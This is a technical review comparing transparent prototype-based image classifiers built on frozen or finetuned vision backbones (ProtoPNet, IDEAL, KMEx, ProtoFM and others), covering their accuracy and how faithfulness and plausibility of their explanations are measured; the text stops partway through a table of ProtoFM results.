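# Transparent image classifiers built on frozen pretrained vision backbones: accuracy and explanation quality

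## Frozen backbones, readable heads and how explanations are scored

Most modern image classifiers have two parts. A large neural network, the *backbone*, turns an image into lists of numbers called features. A much smaller part, the *head*, turns the features into a decision such as "clay-colored sparrow". One group trains the backbone once, on a very large collection of general photographs, and many others reuse it. The backbone is *frozen* if they leave its weights unchanged and *finetuned* if they continue training it on their own images.

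A *transparent classifier* is one whose final decision a person can read off from a few inspectable quantities, such as the points an image gets for resembling each of several training photographs. Building one on a frozen backbone is appealing because the backbone needs no further training and only the small head has to be readable. The weakness is that the head works on features nobody has explained. It therefore helps to ask separately whether an explanation looks right to people, whether it reflects what the classifier computes, and whether anything explains the backbone.

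### Feature maps, tokens and pretraining

A ResNet is a convolutional network that slides small filters over the image, layer after layer, and ends with a coarse grid of feature vectors, the *feature map*. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid is typically 7 by 7, so each vector represents a square about 32 pixels wide plus much of its surroundings. Averaging the 49 vectors gives one vector for the whole image.

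A *vision transformer* (ViT) cuts the image into squares, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, and makes a vector from each. Its layers then mix information between all the vectors through a mechanism called attention. The output is one *patch token* per square (256 for a 224-pixel image and 14-pixel squares) and one extra vector, the *CLS token*, which has no square of its own and serves as a summary of the image. Arranged in rows and columns, the patch tokens also form a feature map, and *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses them that way. But attention has mixed information from the rest of the image into each patch token, which matters when an explanation presents a square as the reason for a decision. Some ViTs have additional register tokens that take up part of this global information.

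The pretraining method determines what the features are good for. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict human labels, usually the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels. DINO, for example, trains a "student" network to match the output of a slowly updated "teacher" copy when the two receive different crops of the same photograph. Its successor, DINOv2, adds a training objective for individual patches and uses a far larger image collection. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tell me why* that patch-level objectives yield strong local features, citing good results in segmentation (outlining objects pixel by pixel). CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images until matching pairs get similar vectors, so one can compare a CLIP image vector directly with a phrase such as "red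 beak".

The new task usually comes from a small set of standard datasets:

- CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with the positions of 15 kinds of body part.
- Stanford Cars has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models.
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 60,000 tiny images, 32 pixels wide, in 10 or 100 everyday categories.
- FunnyBirds has 50,500 computer-rendered images of 50 invented bird species. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, built each species from its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, so that a researcher can delete the beak and render the same bird again.

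### How much training "frozen" still allows

At one end of the range, Zhu and colleagues use no gradient training. They first collect the patch tokens that a frozen backbone produces for each species, drop the background, and sort the rest into a few clusters of roughly equal size. The mean of each cluster becomes a *prototype*, a reference point in feature space to which they compare new images. These are called *part prototypes* because each is meant to represent a region such as the beak rather than the whole bird.

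A *linear probe* adds one trained linear layer to the frozen backbone. The score for class $c$ is $\hat{y}_c = w_c^\top a$, where $a$ is the frozen feature vector and $w_c$ the learned weights for that class. With 768 features and 200 species, the probe has about 154,000 weights. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on supervised, self-supervised and CLIP backbones, which they froze to isolate the effect of pretraining on the explanations.

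Other models use larger heads. ProtoFM, by Turbé and colleagues, puts a projector, a set of trainable prototypes and a linear layer with positive weights on top of the frozen backbone, for a total of about a million trained parameters (1.3 million on CUB and Cars). *DINO-QPM* (2026) uses a trained multilayer adapter to map the frozen patch tokens into a task-specific feature space. A sparse decision layer then assigns a few of the resulting features to each class.

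In a second stage after clustering, Zhu and colleagues insert a new transformer block into the backbone and train it while keeping every original weight fixed. The block starts as an identity function because some of its weights are zero, and training then moves it away from that point. A block in a ViT of the common "base" size has roughly seven million weights, several times as many as the whole ProtoFM head. Training the block changes the features that reach the head, which are what an explanation is about, so this method is better thought of as a light form of finetuning than as using a frozen backbone.

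Accuracies are not directly comparable between methods that train the features to different degrees, and the differences can be large. On CUB, with base-size DINOv2 backbones, Zhu and colleagues get 78.0% from clustering alone and 91.0% after training the inserted block. Turbé and colleagues report 86.3% for ProtoFM and quote 89.6% for a linear probe. The gap between ProtoFM's 86.3% and the 91.0% is not evidence of better prototypes, because ProtoFM leaves the features unchanged and the inserted block does not. The amount of training can vary even within one table. Zhu and colleagues inserted one block for their own method and three for the older prototype networks they compared it with, because three gave those networks their best results.

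### ProtoPNet and the case for readable models

The argument for readable vision models, and the design that made them popular, both took for granted a backbone trained for the task.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to the usual practice of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. She argued that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and make the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell when. She also objected that heat maps over pixels show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one photograph of a dog look essentially the same. She proposed constraining the form of the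 model so that its own computation serves as the explanation.

For images, her main example was ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed with her as a co-author. Its convolutional layers turn a bird photograph into a 7-by-7 feature map. The network also stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all for CUB, each a vector of the same length as one cell of the map. For a prototype $p$, it finds the closest cell $z$ and converts the distance into a similarity score:

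$$g_p = \max_{z} \, \log \frac{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite. The score is high when some cell lies very near the prototype and close to zero when none does. A final linear layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species. One photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. (Many later models use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their distance. Eight of the 14 models that Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, list still use Euclidean distance.)

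ProtoPNet is trained in three steps. The first uses gradient descent to adjust the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, while the final-layer weights stay fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other species. One loss term pulls at least one patch of each training image towards a prototype of its species, and another pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. The second step replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training image of its species, so ProtoPNet can show the prototype as a picture. The third step retrains only the final layer, with a penalty that drives the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it is not a jay".

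Adding prototypes reduced accuracy modestly at most in Chen and colleagues' tests on cropped CUB images. The largest drop was 3.5 percentage points, from 81.5% to 78.0% with a ResNet-152, and accuracy rose with two older networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, gives the usual reasons for considering them readable by design: the decision layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but it does not guarantee that the prototypes are meaningful or that closeness in feature space corresponds to a resemblance a person would recognise.

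That last point matters more when the backbone is frozen, because training can no longer reshape the feature space. ProtoPNet's training can do this until the patches cluster around the prototypes. According to Turbé and colleagues, all prototype models before theirs trained the backbone along with the head. The frozen version works only if pretraining has already placed similar parts, such as beaks, close together in the feature space, or if the head has enough trained layers to do so afterwards.

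### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise horses by a photographer's watermark that appears on the horse pictures in its training data. The watermark is a *confounder* because it correlates with the class in the data but has nothing to do with horses. A heat map that highlights the watermark is *faithful* because it reflects what the classifier computes, but implausible because a person expects to see the horse highlighted. A map that highlights the horse would be *plausible* but unfaithful, and it would hide the classifier's reliance on the watermark, which its owner needs to know about.

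Hesse and colleagues use "correctness" for faithfulness and "coherence" for how reasonable an explanation seems to a human. They also point out that people cannot directly judge whether an explanation of a complex network is correct. A user study can therefore show that people find prototypes sensible or useful, but not that the explanations are faithful. Tests of faithfulness are rare even in medical imaging, where the stakes are high. In their survey of that field, *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), Le, Nguyen and colleagues examined 101 core papers on prototypes. Of these, 26 give explicit part-based or case-based explanations, and only four test whether those explanations are faithful.

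A transparent head makes part of an explanation faithful by design. If the class score is a weighted sum of ten similarities, a list of the ten terms shows exactly how the head computes the score from the features. This guarantee does not cover the backbone's computation of the features, or the picture shown beside each term. ProtoPNet, for example, draws its heat map by enlarging a 7-by-7 grid to the size of the image, and the highlighted pixels need not be the ones that produced the score.

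### The scores

Several scores recur in this literature under names that suggest more than they measure.

| Score | What it measures | Faithfulness or plausibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether a prototype marks the same body part in different images | Neither, though it leans towards plausibility |
| Stability | Whether a prototype keeps marking the same part under slight noise | Neither |
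| Distinctiveness | How little the regions marked by one class's prototypes overlap | Neither |
| Plausibility | How much of the explanation falls where people expect, such as on the object | Plausibility |
| Grid pointing game | How much of a class's attribution map falls on the image of that class in a grid of several | Neither strictly; a proxy for faithfulness |
| FunnyBirds mean explainability score | Whether the parts an explanation marks are the parts that change the output | Mostly faithfulness |
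| Explanation size | How many prototypes a classifier uses, in all or for one image | Neither |

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) introduced two measures, consistency and stability, in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. They centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the point where a prototype responds most strongly and note which of CUB's 15 kinds of body part fall inside. A prototype is consistent if the same part falls inside the box in at least 80% of the test images of its species, and the consistency score is the share of prototypes that are consistent. To measure stability, they add random noise to the image and count how often the list of parts in the box stays exactly the same. Because consistency relies on parts that people have named, it tends to reward plausibility. A prototype that tracked a colour found on the wing of one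 bird and the breast of another would fail, even if it described the classifier accurately.

The original ProtoPNet did poorly, with consistency between 15.1% and 31.6% on five convolutional backbones. Huang and colleagues also found that more accurate prototype networks tended to be more consistent, but this does not seem to hold generally. When Zhu and colleagues put ProtoPNet on DINOv2, with three prototypes per species instead of the original ten, accuracy rose to 88.5% and consistency fell to 0.8%. Stability was 68.4%, so a prototype can stay on the same part of a bird when noise is added to the image, yet mark different parts in different birds.

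To calculate distinctiveness, Zhu and colleagues draw a box of fixed size around the strongest response of each prototype of the true class. They compute the overlap of every pair of boxes (the shared area divided by the combined area), average over pairs and images, and subtract the result from 1. ProtoPNet on DINOv2 scored 5.8%, which means that its three prototypes per species marked nearly the same spot. A high score does not prove quality, because prototypes scattered over the background would also score high. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a comprehensiveness score, which measures how well the marked regions together cover the object.

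*Attribution maps* give each pixel or region a share in the decision. The same formula can measure their plausibility and score them in the grid pointing game. Gairola and colleagues write it as $s = A^R / \sum A$, where the positive attribution inside a region $R$ is divided by all the positive attribution in the image. For plausibility, $R$ is a box around the object. In the grid pointing game, the researcher tiles several images of different classes into one, computes the map for one class, and sets $R$ to that class's tile. An evenly spread map would score 0.25 on a two-by-two grid and 0.11 on a three-by-three grid, the chance levels that *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) marks in its plots.

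The grid makes it harder to score well by highlighting every object, but the test still assumes that the classifier drew its evidence for the class from the right tile. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) points out that the entire grid influences the class scores, so a map that highlights a neighbouring tile may reflect a real influence. Its stricter alternative passes each tile through the network's spatial layers separately, which fixes in advance which tiles can affect which score.

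FunnyBirds comes closest to testing faithfulness directly, because deleting a part shows how much the classifier depended on it. Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training data, so a bird without a beak is not a strange input that might upset the classifier for unrelated reasons. Their score averages three components:

- *Completeness* asks whether the marked parts alone preserve the prediction, whether deleting them changes it, and whether they include enough parts to identify the species. It also penalises marking parts that make no difference.
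- *Correctness* compares the importance that the explanation gives each part with the drop in the class score when that part disappears. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means no relation between the two rankings.
- *Contrastivity* asks for explanations of two other classes that each share two parts with the bird, and checks that each explanation favours the parts belonging to its own class.

When Turbé and colleagues tested PIP-Net, an earlier part-prototype model, on FunnyBirds, it got a perfect 1.00 for consistency but 0.00 for contrastivity. Its prototypes marked the same parts every time, but not the parts that distinguish one class from another.

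Turbé and colleagues report mean scores of 0.92 for ProtoFM and 0.64 for PIP-Net, but these figures match an average of five numbers, made up of the three components plus classification accuracy and insensitivity to background objects. Averaging only the three components gives 0.88 for ProtoFM and 0.40 for PIP-Net, and leaves the order of the four models they tested unchanged. However, they also compare the 0.92 with the scores Hesse and colleagues gave 24 combinations of model and explanation method, and that comparison should use 0.88. Hesse and colleagues doubted that any single score is enough to compare methods properly. FunnyBirds results also come from classifiers trained on cartoon birds, so they apply to real photographs only by analogy.

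Explanation size is measured in two ways. *Global size* is the number of prototypes with a non-zero weight in the head, and *local size* is the number that take part in one prediction. On CUB, ProtoPNet has a global size of 2,000 and a local size of 10, while ProtoFM has 74 and 6. A short explanation is easier to read but may still explain the decision poorly. Users normally see a sheet with the top three or four prototypes, and Turbé and colleagues found that these often make up less than half of the class score. They propose printing this share on every sheet.

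## Classifying by the nearest training images in a fixed feature space

The simplest transparent head stores training images with their labels and gives a new image the label of the stored image it most resembles. Researchers routinely use a version of this, *k-nearest-neighbour* (k-NN) classification, to measure how good a frozen backbone is. In the standard test on ImageNet, which *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) follows, the *k* most similar training images vote on the class, and closer images get more weight. This needs no training, but ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so nobody can inspect everything the classifier relies on. A prototype classifier stores only a selection of the training images.

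### The IDEAL framework

Angelov, Kangin and Zhang (2025), in *IDEAL*, tested such selections on several frozen backbones. They write the classifier as

$$\hat{y} = h\big(\{d(x, p) : p \in P\}\big)$$

where $P$ is the set of prototypes, $d$ measures how far the new image $x$ is from a prototype $p$, and $h$ turns the distances into a class. ProtoPNet fits this form too, with a $d$ that compares patches and an $h$ that is a trained linear layer. Angelov and colleagues mostly use the simplest choices. Their $d$ is the Euclidean distance between the vectors of two whole images, and their $h$ picks the class of the nearest prototype:

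$$\hat{y} = \text{class}\Big(\arg\min_{p \in P} \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(p) \rVert_2\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the frozen backbone. Neither $d$ nor $h$ adds any weights, so there is nothing to train. Building the classifier means running every training image through the backbone once, choosing prototypes for each class separately and storing their vectors.

The explanation of a decision is the winning image and its distance, which gives a local size of 1. The decision also depends on the other prototypes, because each of them had to be farther away. *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives the full rule for a related classifier, using a goose prototype as an example. If an image is more like that prototype than like any prototype from another class, it is classified as a goose. With four prototypes for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the rule requires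 3,996 comparisons.

### Averages or real images

The baseline for choosing prototypes is to take training images at random. A more selective method, xDNN, comes from Angelov and Soares (2019), in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, who applied it to the features of a pretrained VGG-16. It reads the images of one class one at a time and gives each feature vector $z$ a density,

$$D(z) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert z - \mu \rVert^2 / \sigma^2}$$

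where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the vectors so far. The density is 1 at the mean and falls with distance from it. An image becomes a new prototype if its density is higher than that of every existing prototype, or lower than that of every one. Otherwise it joins the group around the nearest prototype. The prototypes therefore include both typical and unusual members of the class, and nobody has to set their number in advance. Angelov and Soares describe them as real images, but their update formula also shifts a prototype's vector whenever an image joins its group, so the vector can drift away from the picture.

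*K-means* clustering divides a class's images into a chosen number of clusters so that the images lie as close as possible to their cluster's mean. Either the means or the training images nearest to them can serve as prototypes.

Averages classify better, because a single photograph has peculiarities of pose, lighting and background that averaging cancels out. Suppose a cluster has mean $m$ and the nearest real image has the vector $m + e$. Averaged over the images $z$ in the cluster, the squared distances satisfy

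$$\overline{\lVert z - (m + e) \rVert^2} = \overline{\lVert z - m \rVert^2} + \lVert e \rVert^2$$

so the real image is a worse match for its own cluster than the mean is. The extra term differs from one prototype to the next, and some images near the border between two classes end up on the wrong side.

The drawback is that the user can see only the cluster's members, or one of them as a stand-in, and not the mean itself. No photograph produced the mean vector, and the backbone cannot turn a vector back into an image. A stand-in is slightly misleading, because the classifier measured the distance to the mean, not to that picture.

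Angelov and colleagues used ViT-L, a large vision transformer, to measure how much accuracy is lost by using real images. Besides CIFAR, they tested on STL-10 (photographs in ten everyday categories), Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds), EuroSAT (satellite images of land use) and Caltech-101 (101 kinds of object).

| Dataset | Averages (%) | Nearest real images (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
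| CIFAR-10 | 96.48 | 95.62 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.18 | 78.75 | 3.43 |
| STL-10 | 99.71 | 99.56 | 0.15 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 95.78 | 94.76 | 1.02 |
| EuroSAT | 88.93 | 83.97 | 4.96 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.08 | 93.74 | 2.34 |

Taking a vote among several real images recovers much of the accuracy lost by using real images instead of averages. With a base-size ViT on CIFAR-10, accuracy is 95.59% with averages and 94.04% with the single nearest real image. A vote among the nine nearest real-image prototypes raises the latter to 95.34%, but the user then has nine pictures to look at instead of one.

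The loss in accuracy nearly disappears if the backbone can adapt. In deep nearest centroids, Wang, Han and colleagues train the backbone from scratch together with the prototypes. For the first 90 of 100 passes through ImageNet, the prototypes are cluster averages. They then replace each average with the closest training image and train for ten more passes, during which the features can adjust to the chosen images. With a ResNet-50, accuracy falls only from 76.49% to 76.37%, still slightly above the 76.20% that the same network reaches with an ordinary linear classifier. The features of a frozen backbone cannot adjust, so the choice of prototypes matters much more.

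A third option is to learn the prototype as an image. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) starts from one random training image per class and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent, while the feature network stays fixed. The prototype's image and vector then match exactly, but the image is no longer a real photograph. Unlike IDEAL, the method trains the network on the task before fixing its weights.

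### What the frozen classifier loses in accuracy

The main IDEAL results use the base-size ViT pretrained with SWAG, which learns from photographs labelled with social-media hashtags. The prototypes are 10% of the training images, or 20% for CIFAR-100, except with xDNN, which sets its own number. Every column below except the last uses frozen features.

| Dataset | Random images | xDNN | K-means averages | Linear probe | Finetuned ViT |
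|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.23 | 93.59 | 95.59 | 96.08 | 98.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.39 | 76.24 | 79.12 | 82.79 | 90.29 |
| STL-10 | 98.55 | 98.63 | 99.32 | 98.97 | – |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 90.82 | 96.30 | 94.07 | 94.41 | – |
| EuroSAT | 82.67 | 85.24 | 91.30 | 95.17 | – |
| Caltech-101 | 89.42 | 94.61 | 94.46 | 96.26 | – |

(These are the appendix figures. For xDNN on the pet images, a chart in the main text has 94.3% instead of 96.30%, which would put it level with the averages.)

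On CIFAR-100, the averages fall 11.2 points short of the finetuned network. The linear probe makes it possible to divide this gap. The probe uses the same frozen features and loses 7.5 points to the finetuned network, which is the cost of freezing. Replacing the probe's trained layer with prototypes costs the other 3.7. On CIFAR-10 the same division gives 2.4 points for freezing and 0.5 for the prototypes. So most of the loss comes from the features and not from the readable head, at least for this backbone. (With older convolutional backbones, the total loss is much larger.)

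For the other four datasets, Angelov and colleagues compared the prototypes only with a linear probe, not with a finetuned network, so these results don't show how much accuracy is lost by freezing the backbone. The prototypes slightly beat the probe on STL-10 and come within half a point of it on the pet images. They trail it most on EuroSAT, by 3.9 points. A plausible reason is that satellite images look little like the pretraining photographs, so distance in the unadjusted feature space is a poorer guide to the class. A trained layer can give more weight to the features that matter for land use, whereas plain Euclidean distance weights all features equally.

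### Training time and the number of prototypes

Building the k-means classifier on CIFAR-10 took 925 seconds on one GPU, compared with 15,282 seconds for finetuning the ViT. On CIFAR-100, the times were 673 and 15,536 seconds. Most of the k-means time goes to running the images through the backbone, since even random selection took 597 seconds on CIFAR-10.

The time saved over a linear probe is less clear. Angelov and colleagues report 15,565 seconds for the probe on CIFAR-10, slightly more than for full finetuning. They trained it for 25 passes at about 620 seconds each, close to the time needed to compute the features once, so they probably ran the whole backbone again on every pass. If the features are stored after the first pass, training a probe takes little more time than computing them. *Machine Learning within Latent Spaces formed by Foundation Models* (Tomczyk, Angelov and Kangin,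 2024) reports savings of several orders of magnitude for clustering and other light methods on frozen features. In IDEAL's timings, which include computing the features, the saving over finetuning is about 17-fold on CIFAR-10 and 23-fold on CIFAR-100.

A classifier with 5,000 prototypes is hard to inspect as a whole, even if each decision rests on one of them, but far fewer prototypes can give similar accuracy. Angelov and colleagues varied the number with a frozen ResNet-101. On CIFAR-10, using averages as prototypes gave 89.3% accuracy with five per class and 91.7% with 500. Using random images as prototypes gave 78.1% with 12 per class and 87.7% with 500, which is still lower than with five averages.

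On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 68.2% with five averages per class to a peak of 70.3%, then fell to 68.9% with 500. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with 500 averages each one is a single image and the method is ordinary nearest-neighbour classification. This was only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than using five averages per class.

### Adding classes later

When a network learns new classes by gradient descent, the weight changes can ruin its performance on the old classes, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. A frozen backbone with stored prototypes avoids this problem. To add a class, Angelov and colleagues cluster the new images and add the resulting prototypes to the list without changing the existing ones.

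They tested this on CIFAR-100, adding ten classes at a time. With ViT-L, accuracy was 97.3% on the first ten classes and 82.2% on all 100. It fell because there were more classes to confuse, not because of forgetting. Each class has its own clustering, so the order in which classes arrive should make no difference, and the final figure matches the 82.18% that ViT-L reached with all classes available from the start. The two results also agree on Caltech-101 (96.05% and 96.08%). For no obvious reason, they differ on CIFAR-10, where the incremental run ended at 95.0% and the ordinary one at 96.5%.

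Angelov and colleagues compare IDEAL's 82.2% with 65.86% for the method in *Online Continual Learning with Contrastive Vision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) and 50.49% for an older method, iCaRL. But those two scores come from an easier test, in which the network is given the group of ten classes an image belongs to and chooses only among those ten, while IDEAL chooses among all 100. On the test with all 100 classes, Wang, Liu and colleagues report 28.83% for their method and 16.31% for iCaRL, so IDEAL's lead is much larger than Angelov and colleagues claimed.

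However, the competing methods were tested under much harder conditions. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a network with 8.9 million parameters on each CIFAR-100 image once, as it arrived, and could store only 1,000 images for review. They mention no pretraining in their description of the training. IDEAL used ViT-L, which has about 300 million parameters and was extensively pretrained, and stored 5,000 prototypes. The result shows the value of a good pretrained backbone for this problem. Showing that prototypes are a better way to add classes would require testing the competing methods with the same backbone.

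### What the distance tells a user

Two examples from the pet dataset, both photographs of Abyssinian cats, show how a user would read an explanation. The prototypes are real images.

| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype | Abyssinian, 26.09 | Bengal, 34.24 |
| Second nearest | Abyssinian, 27.17 | Maine Coon, 35.45 |
| Third nearest | Egyptian Mau, 27.66 | Bengal, 35.99 |
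| Farthest | Keeshond (a dog), 57.66 | English Setter (a dog), 56.69 |

The classifier labels the first photograph "Abyssinian" and the second "Bengal" because those are the breeds of the nearest prototypes. The margin over the next breed is small both times (1.6 and 1.2), so the margin alone would hardly have shown that the second match is poor. The distances are more informative, since the nearest prototype is less than half as far away as the farthest in the first case, but 60% as far in the second. The second cat is not much like anything in the list, and the classifier has picked the least bad match. A large distance gives the user a reason to check the answer.

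Angelov and colleagues say that misclassified images tend to lie farther from their nearest prototype, but they support this only with one correct and one wrong decision from each of three datasets. The wrong decision has the larger distance each time, for example 37.0 against 27.8 on STL-10 and 35.7 against 22.5 on Caltech-101. They do not report how many wrong decisions, or how many correct ones, lie beyond a given distance. A user would need both figures to rely on distance as a warning of error.

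They also argue that distances are comparable between datasets because the frozen feature space is always the same. But in one of their bird examples, the frozen ViT correctly identifies a black-footed albatross whose nearest prototype is 39.1 away, farther than in any of the three errors. A cut-off would therefore probably have to be set separately for each dataset.

Even a reliable distance would not explain why two images are close. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) criticises calling nearest-neighbour classifiers "self-interpretable", because that depends on whether people can understand the individual examples and their features. In one of its examples, the features are the pixels of a handwritten digit, so an explanation can list the 13 of 784 pixels that would have to change for the classifier to answer "9". The same kind of explanation for a frozen ViT's features would be a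 list of unnamed numbers.

### KMEx: the same head on a network trained for the task

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2024) presents KMEx, a method for converting a network already trained for a task into a prototype classifier. KMEx keeps the trained backbone, runs k-means on the features of each class, and replaces the final layer with a rule that picks the class of the nearest cluster average. This head is the same as IDEAL's with k-means averages. Each prototype is an average of features, so KMEx again displays the closest training image in its place.

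The features differ because Gautam and colleagues used a ResNet-34 already trained on each target dataset, so the classes were well separated before clustering. With only five prototypes per class (20 for a two-class face dataset), accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original network's on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 85.6% to 85.3%. These results reflect only the accuracy lost by changing the head, so they don't conflict with IDEAL's larger losses. In KMEx, "without retraining" means only that the conversion needs no training beyond what the backbone has already had on the task.

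Gautam and colleagues also checked whether classifiers use the prototypes they display. They call a prototype *ghosted* if it is never the most similar one for any training image. In a version of ProtoPNet with whole-image prototypes, between 16% and 70% were ghosted, depending on the dataset. A user who studied the ghosted prototypes would have learned about concepts that play no part in classifying the training data. KMEx had none, as expected, since k-means places each prototype in the middle of a group of training images.

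The "faithfulness of explanations" measure compares the converted classifier's attribution maps with those of the original network. KMEx comes out closest by a wide margin, which is unsurprising because KMEx and the original network share a backbone. The result shows that the conversion preserved the original network's maps, but the measure does not test whether those maps reflect what either classifier computes.

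In a preliminary test on an early version of the CUB bird dataset, Gautam and colleagues compared whole-image prototypes with prototypes of smaller regions. Accuracy was 78.4% with whole-image prototypes, against 78.6% for the original ResNet-34. It fell to 70.0% when they clustered the 49 cells of the feature map and let each cell vote on the species. Some of the resulting prototypes showed background, which suggests that the network had learned to use it.

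### Patch-level successors

*DINO-KNN* (2026) applies the same idea to image patches for segmentation. It uses a frozen vision transformer, DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2), to compute patch tokens for a few annotated images. It stores these tokens and labels each patch of a new image by a vote among its nearest stored patches. The method has no trained parameters.

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, apply IDEAL's setting to images of the digestive tract. They cluster the patch tokens of a small frozen ViT into 5 to 15 prototypes each for normal and abnormal tissue. For each patch of a new image, they convert the similarity to every prototype into a word such as "low", "medium" or "high". This gives rules such as "if similarity to abnormal tissue is high, the patch is abnormal". They then classify the whole image by a vote over its patches.

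Their comparison is better controlled than IDEAL's because they tested the rules only against classifiers that use the same frozen features, leaving out networks like ProtoPNet that also train the backbone. With a backbone pretrained on endoscopy images, the rules came within a few points of a linear probe on AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes. The gap was larger with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet.

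The classification datasets label only whole images, so clustering treats every patch of an abnormal image as abnormal, including the healthy tissue around a lesion. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis acknowledge that this may pull the "abnormal" prototypes towards the general look of such images and away from the lesion. The voting rule has a similar effect. An image is classified as abnormal if at least half of its 196 patches are, so an image with a small polyp meets the threshold only if many of the patches around the polyp are also classified as abnormal. A patch displayed as an example of abnormal tissue may therefore be healthy.

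## Comparing image parts with learned part prototypes

The endoscopy rules can miss a small polyp because every patch inherits the label of its whole image and all patches count equally. A head trained on the patch tokens can avoid this because it can learn from image labels alone which patches are evidence for a class. However, trained layers then usually stand between the frozen features and the pictures a user sees. One of the heads below has no such layer, and the largest head has 57 million weights.

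### The scoring sheet

The usual design comes from a model that did train its backbone. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net*, treat each channel of a convolutional network's last feature map as one prototype. At every location, a softmax turns the channel values into probabilities that add up to 1, and training pushes each patch towards a single prototype. The highest probability anywhere in the image is the prototype's presence score $s_n$, and the score of class $c$ is

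$$o_c = \sum_n w_{cn}\, s_n, \qquad w_{cn} \ge 0$$

Because no weight is negative, finding a part can only add to a class's score, so a user can read the result as a scoring sheet. An image with none of the known parts scores close to zero for every class, so the network can leave it unclassified.

PIP-Net's training starts without class labels. The network receives two altered versions of the same image, and the loss is low if the network assigns each patch to the same prototype in both. A second loss term requires every prototype to appear in each batch, since otherwise the network could assign every patch to the same prototype. Nauta and colleagues then train the backbone and the linear layer together on the class labels.

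With a frozen backbone this is impossible, because the channels cannot turn into prototypes. The head needs prototypes of its own.

### How ProtoFM scores an image

ProtoFM, the model by Turbé and colleagues, keeps the scoring sheet and leaves a base-size DINOv2 unchanged. It processes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as follows:

1. The frozen backbone outputs 256 patch tokens of 768 numbers each.
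2. A trained projector maps every token to a new vector.
3. The head computes the cosine similarity between each projected token and each of 300 trained prototypes. This gives a matrix $A$, in which $A_{i,n}$ is how strongly patch $i$ belongs to prototype $n$.
4. For each prototype, the head averages the $k$ highest activations in the image. This average, $h_n$, takes the place of PIP-Net's maximum and depends less on a single stray patch.
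5. A linear layer with non-negative weights adds up the class scores.

A sparsity loss removes most of the prototypes from the decision. On CUB, 74 of the 300 prototypes keep a non-zero weight, and a typical prediction uses about six.

Most of the 1.3 million trained weights appear to be in the projector. If the prototypes are as long as the backbone's tokens, they account for 230,000 weights and the class layer for 200 species adds another 60,000, which leaves about a million for the projector. The resemblance between a patch and a prototype on a ProtoFM sheet is therefore measured in the projected space, which can differ from DINOv2's own.

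An alignment loss limits how far the prototype assignments can depart from the backbone's original tokens. For pairs of patches, some from the same image and some from different images, it compares the similarity of their tokens with the similarity of their assignments. If the token similarity is above a threshold, the loss makes the assignments more similar, and otherwise it makes them less similar. Turbé and colleagues rejected a simpler loss that multiplies the token similarity by one minus the assignment similarity. That product is zero when every patch is assigned to the same prototype, and in their tests the head collapsed to this solution.

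Removing the alignment loss lowers ProtoFM's consistency on FunnyBirds from 0.65 to 0.37 but hardly changes its accuracy (95.8% with the loss, 96.0% without). Turbé and colleagues see this as a further reason to freeze the backbone. The experiment shows that DINOv2's similarities are a useful guide for the prototypes, but not that freezing is better, since they tested no version with a finetuned backbone.

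ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with a real patch during training, whereas ProtoFM keeps its prototypes as free vectors and shows the user the training patches nearest to them. These patches only approximate the prototypes, just as the photographs in IDEAL only approximate the cluster averages they represent.

### ProtoFM's accuracy

| Dataset | Frozen backbone | ProtoFM | Linear probe, as quoted |
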